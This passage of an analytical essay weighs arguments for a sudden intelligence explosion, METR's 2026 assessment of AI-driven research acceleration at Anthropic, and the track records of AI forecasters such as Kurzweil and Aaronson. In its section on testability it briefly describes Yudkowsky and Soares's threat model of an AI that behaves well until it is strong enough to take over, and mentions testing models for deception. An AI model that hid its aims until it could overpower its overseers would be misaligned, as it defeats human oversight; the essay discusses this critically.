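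The proportionality thesis corresponds roughly to the claim that λ is at least as large as β. Yudkowsky's chain reaction is the case where λ is larger. The model also allows an explosion so mild that people living through it might not recognise it, a possibility that neither Chalmers nor Yudkowsky stressed. When λ exceeds β by 0.1, ten doublings take three quarters as long as they would with steady growth.

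### Estimates of λ and β

If a technology grows at a steady rate while research effort rises, the ratio λ/β equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the number of transistors rose two-million-fold, which gives a ratio of about 5. For the whole American economy, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain growth of about 2% a year, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only the ratio for chips is above the threshold for explosive growth.

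AI software seems to lie in between. In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They thought that fully automating AI research would probably produce more than three years of progress in one year, but was unlikely to produce more than ten. A ratio of 1.2 is barely above the threshold. If λ is 0.6, for example, β is 0.5 and the difference is 0.1, the value in the table.

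Such estimates depend on how fast algorithms have improved, which researchers disagree about by large factors. They also depend on how many people were working on the problem and how much computing they used. If an improvement came mostly from bigger experiments, a calculation that credits it to the researchers overestimates λ. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a different kind of estimate, from interviews with AI researchers, that automated research could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

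### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom has given good enough reasons to accept them. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He makes several objections:

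- The claim is extraordinary, and so needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A process that improves many things at once soon runs into whichever one it can't improve.
- Energy, materials and the size of atoms set physical limits.
- Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance on tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

Defenders have answered each objection, some more convincingly than others. The model already includes the rising difficulty of ideas, as β, so that objection works only if β is larger than λ, which it wasn't in chips. Physical limits would matter if they lay close to human ability, but the human brain runs on 20 watts and its size was constrained by the birth canal. Few of Thorstad's opponents need growth to continue for ever, either. Chalmers explicitly said that the argument could be restricted to,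 say, 100 generations, provided that they were enough to reach superintelligence. Progress in chess and weather prediction that looks slow on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Elo ratings.

The demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. But Turing worked when the field was new and its easiest discoveries were still available, so this one example is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making progress. He gave suggestive reasons, but no measurement, for thinking that recalcitrance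 might be low around human level.

AI researchers long doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, people who had published at two leading conferences gave a median probability of 10% that it would do so within two years. Even if the singularity hypothesis is wrong, machines that improved at an ordinary exponential rate would eventually pass the best humans, though with more warning.

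### Kelly's objection and the shortage of computing

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the mistake he finds in all such arguments "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In a 2008 essay of that title, and again in 2017, he argued that thinking alone doesn't produce knowledge. Even a brilliant mind couldn't work out how to stop ageing just by reading everything biologists have written, because most of the facts it needs are not there. Somebody has to find them by experiment, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up the processes in cells and patients that experiments have to wait for.

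Yudkowsky's sum from 1996 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that of the two years needed to double computing speed, one goes on design and the other on building and testing the new chips. Faster machines shrink only the first. The successive doublings then take

2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … years,

and they never take less than one. Computing power still grows faster than before, but it becomes infinite only after an infinite time.

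A smarter researcher can choose better experiments, learn more from each result and replace some experiments with simulations, so a fixed year of testing is too pessimistic. The objection is also weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers. AI might therefore become superintelligent before anyone had seen it cure a disease. But those experiments need chips, and the supply of chips depends on factories, which run at the slow physical pace Kelly had in mind.

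The dispute then depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Two reasonable models of the same data led to opposite forecasts. The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily and automated researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. The other model took into account that the experiments worth running have grown along with the largest AI models. It gave an elasticity of about zero, which means that extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

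In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa took a position between these extremes. He guessed that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive, because research needs compute as well as labour. He also warned against judging productivity by the amount of code produced. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, and some of the extra programs, which nobody would have bothered to write before, have perhaps 5% to 20% of the value of normal code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

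### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff looked for the feedback directly at Anthropic. The company gave them internal data on its models, computing and researchers, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

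The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

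METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's rate of model improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would still be nearly 1.2. AI was mostly assisting people rather than doing research alone, although METR saw signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

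Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The employees' figures are hard to reconcile with the measured rate even if limited compute holds researchers back. If the relation Kwa guessed is a constant power law, making researchers 12 times as productive would speed up research about fourfold, twice what METR found.

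The public cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement published by ETV Bharat that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's researchers as saying that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

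If METR is right, AI is helping people build better AI by a substantial amount, so the first half of the feedback argument is no longer speculative. For an explosion, the extra progress also has to increase the rate of progress further, and do so repeatedly. If a new research assistant doubled the rate once and then stopped getting more useful, scores would climb twice as fast for a time, as they have at Anthropic, but growth would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

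A year of data is too little to separate these possibilities. Mowshowitz says the public models alone fit a single jump in ability, with Claude Mythos, followed by improvement at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its researchers had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and were not confident in this conclusion. They also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

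The result also depends on the index. Chalmers pointed out that if an intelligence explosion occurs on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. If the number of index points gained per year doubles, the rate of progress has doubled only in those units, and the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

The feedback argument has given forecasters a new trend to extrapolate. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The usual objections to extending a short trend apply to this forecast but not to Good's argument.

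### Whether anyone can test the argument

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book on different grounds in their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and hopes to automate all work, so they do not appear to doubt that AI will become powerful. They argue that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no distinctive prediction that anybody could check before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so good behavior is no evidence against their theory, even though bad behavior seems to confirm their fears.

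Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial reply in the book. They say that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not, just as we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without predicting where each molecule will go. This is true, and it explains why they give no dates. But people are confident about the ice because they have often seen ice melt and because the theory of heat has passed many other tests, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence emerge.

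A better reply is that some parts of the argument could be publicly shown to be wrong, including the feedback from AI doing AI research. If λ is greater than β and computing is not a tight constraint, Anthropic's rate of improvement should rise well above twice its old level as AI takes over more of the research. If AI is doing most of the research by the end of 2027 and the rate is still about double, either ideas are getting harder to find as fast as the machines improve or a shortage of chips is slowing progress. Yudkowsky and Soares could then still be right about what a superintelligence would do, but they would have lost their main reason for expecting one to arrive suddenly.

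Their claim that a superintelligence would have goals incompatible with human survival is much harder to test this way. Researchers can test today's models for deception and track whether it becomes more or less common as the models improve. But they can't learn from a weak model how it would behave with the power to take over, which is the case the book is about.

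## How the forecasters and the sceptics have done

People have been predicting dates for intelligent machines since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. It is still hard to compare optimists and sceptics fairly, because anyone could check in 2001 whether AGI had arrived by 2000, but nobody can disprove a forecast that it won't arrive before 2100 until a developer builds it. Until then, only optimists will have missed their dates, however poor the sceptics' judgement was. But both sides also made predictions about particular technologies, and gave reasons that later events have supported or undermined.

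### Scoring Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. His admirers often quote a success rate of 86%, which counts the first two groups as correct. He had earlier claimed that 102 out of 108 were correct.

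He explained each mark, so readers can see how generous he was. He had predicted that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare, and marked this correct because the United States had about 5,500 drones by 2009. He marked as essentially correct his prediction that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, though his first example, the Raven-B, was a surveillance drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet. He also gave himself full marks for predicting lifetime patient records in computer databases, noting that he had not said they would be common.

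Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes his method. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. The volunteers marked each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong allowed the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers not to give an ambiguous prediction the benefit of the doubt, but also not to mark one down for being obvious. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments.

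In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reported that 42% of these assessments were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The results were much worse: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (Slashdot, *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*).

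The lowest score comes from the software engineer Dan Luu. In *Futurist predictions*, he graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer of Kurzweil had cited as proof of the 86% figure, and found 7% of them accurate.

| Who did the scoring | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
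| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. One of Armstrong's readers noticed that Kurzweil seems to call something common if a person can buy it, whatever it costs and however few people do. Kurzweil also argued that his predictions were about decades, so one that came true a few years late was still essentially correct.

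The scorers also divided the text differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which earned Kurzweil a point for saying that most local roads would stay the same. Splitting can also lower his score, because when several predictions depend on the same invention, they all fail if it doesn't arrive.

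Luu was stricter than anyone else and counted near misses as misses. He also thinks Armstrong was wrong to add up all the assessments instead of scoring each prediction first. When Luu averaged the marks for each of the 2019 predictions, three of the 105 came out as true and 32 as false. Averaging makes clear results rarer. If seven volunteers in ten call a prediction true and three call it false, it averages 2.2 on a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, so it counts as only weakly true. But averaging does this at both ends of the scale, so it can't explain why about ten times as many predictions came out false as true.

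Luu also complains that Armstrong's volunteers skipped statements. This matters for the 2009 result, because they made only about a third of the possible assessments. They made 86% for 2019, so that result is more reliable.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what score an ordinary forecaster would get. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself. Luu scored other well-known futurists by his own strict standard, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. By that standard, futurists predict badly and Kurzweil is ordinary among them. The 86% he gave himself isn't credible, and the independent scores suggest that he did fairly well over ten years and badly over twenty.

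### His predictions about computing and about biology

If Kurzweil has engineer's syndrome, his predictions should be less accurate in medicine than in computing. His own ratings don't show this. He rated seven of his first nine health predictions for 2009 correct and two partly correct. But most of them were about computers in medicine, such as digital records, remote consultations and software that reads scans.

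Kurzweil did much worse on biology itself. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to the human life span every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would never run out. According to Luu, American life expectancy was growing by only about 0.2 years a year. Around 2009 Kurzweil moved the date from 2011 to about 2024, and by 2016 he was saying 2029, 18 years later than his first forecast. American life expectancy rose by only about two years between 2001 and 2024.

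He was also too ready to believe good news from laboratories. In his 2010 review he wrote that a cell therapy from a company he advised "has cured pulmonary hypertension, a fatal disease", and added in the same sentence that it was still in human trials.

One of Armstrong's readers looked through the 2019 predictions and, without tallying the results, thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Glasses that caption speech and apps that translate a conversation had arrived, if only just. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the predictions false, all about virtual reality or lifelike telepresence, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. His forecast for brain scanning also failed. Virtual reality is much closer to Kurzweil's own work than ageing is, so a lack of expertise does not fully explain his failures.

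A simpler explanation for the better results in computing is that the field improved steadily for decades, which made it easier for anyone to forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a physicist turned military strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they expected by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to score the list, according to Open Philanthropy. They judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, and fewer than half of those in other fields. Kahn was not a computer engineer, yet his record shows the same pattern as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's poor record on ageing therefore isn't enough to show that his training misled him.

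### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is still open. In 1999 he wrote that machines would claim human-level intelligence by 2029, and in 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. Each man put up $10,000. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people, all by text. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as the people do. This test is far harder than a few minutes of small talk, but it doesn't measure whether a machine can do a person's job.

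Readers of the 2019 scores suggested two ways to correct Kurzweil's dates. One assumes his predictions come true ten years late, which puts human-level AI in 2039. The other assumes everything takes twice as long as he expects, so the 30 years from 1999 become 60 and the date moves to 2059. Either correction would have been reasonable on the evidence of 2019 alone.

AI has since improved faster than most of the technologies on his list. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

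People still contributed to this result. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz said that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, also came close. On the same day, he released an incomplete proof that took a different route, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought the proof was credible and had no major gaps.

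Human-level AI would need much more than this, since the same generation of models still fell short of people on open-ended work in Epoch AI's and METR's tests. But a machine that can do most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis is far beyond what most AI researchers expected in 1999, or even in 2019. With three years to go, a machine could plausibly pass Kapor's test by 2029, though it is uncertain whether one will match people at everything by then.

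If Kurzweil's forecast comes true, that won't mean his method was sound. He expected developers to fulfil it by scanning brains and copying how they work, and they did neither.

### Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg

Other people predicted superintelligence by dates that have passed without it. I. J. Good once suggested 1978, and in his 1965 paper he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Yudkowsky's early date for the Singularity was 2021. In about 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

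Vernor Vinge was more careful. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No superintelligence existed by 2023, but Vinge had predicted only the means to create one. Whether people had the means by then is hard to judge, because the chatbots of 2023 used essentially the same kind of network as the systems of 2026. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range still has four years left.

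Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has perhaps the best record of the four so far. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his estimate for human-level AGI unchanged, with a probability distribution that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He has since said that he formed this view in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially and thought somebody would find good uses for them. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

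Legg specialises in machine learning and wrote his doctorate on machine superintelligence, so he was forecasting within his own field. He started from the same hardware curves as Kurzweil and reached nearly the same date. He also stated how uncertain he was, which Good and the young Yudkowsky mostly didn't. If AGI arrives in 2035, his forecast will have been off by a few years. He made it when most of his colleagues thought the subject was barely respectable.

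### What the sceptics predicted

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but they thought that software as intelligent as a person would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that such knowledge doesn't grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so each step gets harder. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

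Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. To Allen's objection that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, he answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the regular behaviour of a large number of unpredictable events. He pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had got its knowledge by reading 200 million pages of text, not from programmers writing it in. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", saying that researchers struggling with the next step can't imagine the tenth. One pioneer of integrated circuits had told him that engineers trying to make parts five microns wide had thought it wild to talk of parts smaller than one micron.

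Nobody can score Allen and Greaves's date until 2100, but their argument has done badly. AI got from *Jeopardy!* to the Riemann hypothesis in 15 years while scientists still understood little about how people think. Kurzweil was also wrong about the brain, but he was right that programs could learn from text on a huge scale.

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050, with dates that made them easier to check. He began scoring them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. He predicted that 2023 was the earliest a laboratory would demonstrate a chatbot that could keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so he was very nearly right, whereas many people in 2018 were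 promising such chatbots within a year or two.

Rodney Brooks is one of the world's leading roboticists, but he was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo opened roughly that kind of service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has pointed out that human staff help the cars remotely when they get stuck, so he can argue that they are not fully driverless. Critics would probably have called the same defence an excuse if Kurzweil had made it.

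Brooks doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He could still be right, because AI has improved much more slowly at handling the physical world than at mathematics.

Adam Becker wrote in 2025 that AGI was very far off. He gave no date, so his forecast is harder to prove wrong than Kurzweil's, but it is also less useful because a reader in 2035 will not know whether the period he meant has passed.

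Luu took a quick look at well-known pessimists, including Jaron Lanier and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, and thought they had been no more accurate than the optimists. Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to say the 1970s and 1980s. Kurzweil revised his predictions about life expectancy in much the same way.

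### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

The most instructive sceptic is the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because he has recorded his views at each stage. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson agreed with Kurzweil that a singularity was physically possible and perhaps desirable, but he was not convinced that it would come before 2045, or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia.

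His main reason came from his own subject, where theorists can often state a problem clearly and still have no idea how to solve it, or even how far away the solution is. They learn to look instead for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He had also studied AI, and had seen exciting progress but a very long way to go.

Yudkowsky answered Aaronson in the comments. He agreed that Moore's law was no use for timing AI, but said nobody could conclude from this that AI was far away. He said Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it would take a long time. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before it was achieved, and still looked that way five years before.

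Aaronson considered himself very uncertain, but his guess was more confident than it sounds. Someone who expects an average wait of 500 years, with the same chance of a breakthrough each year, gives the breakthrough only about a 6% chance of arriving between 2008 and 2040.

By 2022 he was admitting that he had completely failed to predict the success of deep learning. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes a comment in which he recalled hearing the idea, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would simply emerge once computers were as fast as the brain. He had thought it "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard". In his view, computing cycles were not "magical pixie dust", and working out what to do with them might take centuries.

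Aaronson examined his mistake at length in *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023. In his defence, he argued that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a key to intelligence, and hadn't foreseen that simply enlarging neural networks would work so well. He thought Kurzweil had come closer, but that Kurzweil's other dates were too absurdly precise to have come from a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have led him to the right answer. He decided he had been wrong to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, and to treat ignorance as a reason to expect that things would stay much the same.

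Several specialists admitted in the comments that they had done no better. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, said that in 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory fairly well, and that it implied such progress should be impossible with any method then in sight. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who later criticised METR's chart with Gary Marcus, hadn't foreseen the progress in 2010, 2016 or 2019. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and based on little more than the idea that things follow exponential curves. But he said Kurzweil's past predictions had been better than his own, and that he was leaning more and more towards Kurzweil's side.

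Many of Aaronson's academic colleagues remained sceptical, telling him that language models would soon plateau and would never produce the fundamentally new ideas of the greatest human work. The first commenter, Mark Srednicki, saw no sign that even human-level AI was close. His test was whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, given only the elementary facts the proof needs, and he remarked that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply. Less than three years later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about the primes. That isn't quite the test he set, because Claude could draw on everything mathematicians had published, but it is still very hard to reconcile with the idea that human-level AI was nowhere near.

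In November 2026, Aaronson (2026) announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out a large class of possible advantages for quantum computers. He joked that people should listen to him more, since his prediction had been right.

Two weeks later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic had released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. In 2008 Aaronson had said that people should work on the easier questions that precede the great ones, and AI was now answering those easier questions. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), he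 wrote that the week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity, and that he hoped it would be a singularity only for hard mathematical problems.

### Trends compared with expert judgement

These are only a few people, and both critics and admirers tend to pick examples that suit them. Larger studies show how well people can predict technology, and by which methods.

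In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several formulas on the costs and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They fitted each formula to the early part of a record and checked its forecasts against the rest. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, forecast best. Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it usually did. The sample may make both look more accurate than they are, since people are more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed.

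In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared such formulas with experts. They checked forecasts that specialists in energy technologies had made between 2007 and 2016 against costs in 2019. Extrapolation generally did better than the specialists, though both were usually too pessimistic. Solar power, for example, had become cheaper than almost anyone expected.

This supports Kurzweil's general approach more than his critics usually admit. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is a good guide to the price of a well-measured technology over a decade or so, and specialists who have reasons to expect the line to bend are often wrong. But a price is much easier to forecast than the date of human-level AI, because the technology already exists and everyone agrees how to measure it.

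Forecasts of AI itself have been much less reliable. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions closely resembled old ones that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the forecast.

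Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, people who hope that technology will save them from death predict that it will arrive just before they would otherwise die. It is a popular explanation for Kurzweil's date of 2045, when he would be 97. They compared each forecaster's date with the year in which that person could expect to die, and found no tendency for the two to coincide, though fear of death may still influence Kurzweil.

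Two years later, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five cases in detail, including Kurzweil's 1999 book and Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI research of the 1960s. They judged Dreyfus favourably because he had been right about the programs of his day. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident about AI and that explicit models do better than experts' unaided judgement.

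Forecasters with excellent records in other subjects have underestimated AI too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various risks and for superforecasters, people who had repeatedly predicted world events well. The institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters typically gave this a 2.3% chance. The AI specialists were closer, but still typically gave it only 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

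### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than Kurzweil's curves. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The survey's sample may be biased. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and 43 a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. People who think AGI is impossible or centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about it. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied, and their median date was 2050, ten years later than the median among the AGI conference attendees. Those replies may also be biased, since researchers who consider the question silly probably wouldn't respond.

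Katja Grace and her colleagues reduced this problem by writing to everyone who had published at leading AI conferences. Their results show that expert opinion is unstable. In 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. When respondents were asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording.

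In a newer survey, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when an AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are about two decades later than Kurzweil's, but his target, passing the Turing test, was considerably easier. The panel answered in April and May, six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

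## Whether the diagnosis explains the forecasts

Critics who say that Kurzweil has engineer's syndrome attribute his forecasts to a belief that, because he is a good engineer, he understands biology too. If this explanation is right, it should be possible to show that experts tend to overrate themselves outside their own fields and that engineers are more likely than other people to predict superintelligence.

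### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes a broader version of the same fault in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne traces criticism of such trespassing back to Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates meets craftsmen who think they are wise about everything important because they are good at their crafts.

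For Ballantyne, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. People who know they lack the evidence or the skill have a reason to be less confident, even if their answer is right. He objects only to confident opinions, and thinks people may investigate whatever they like. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, wondered whether merely asking questions of experts in another field counts as trespassing, which it doesn't by Ballantyne's definition.

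Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from at least two fields. For example, finding out what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of when superintelligence will arrive is also hybridized, so anyone who answers it confidently and alone is trespassing in some field outside their own, including a sceptic who says it will never arrive.

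Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles it.
- The trespasser's skills carry over to the other field.

Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. He accepts the first, that the other field has nothing to offer, when scientists use it to ignore astrologers, but he warns that establishing this usually takes considerable effort. The developers of neural networks could have used the same defence against biologists who said that AI had to wait for an understanding of the brain. They would have been largely right, but it took decades of building neural networks to establish that.

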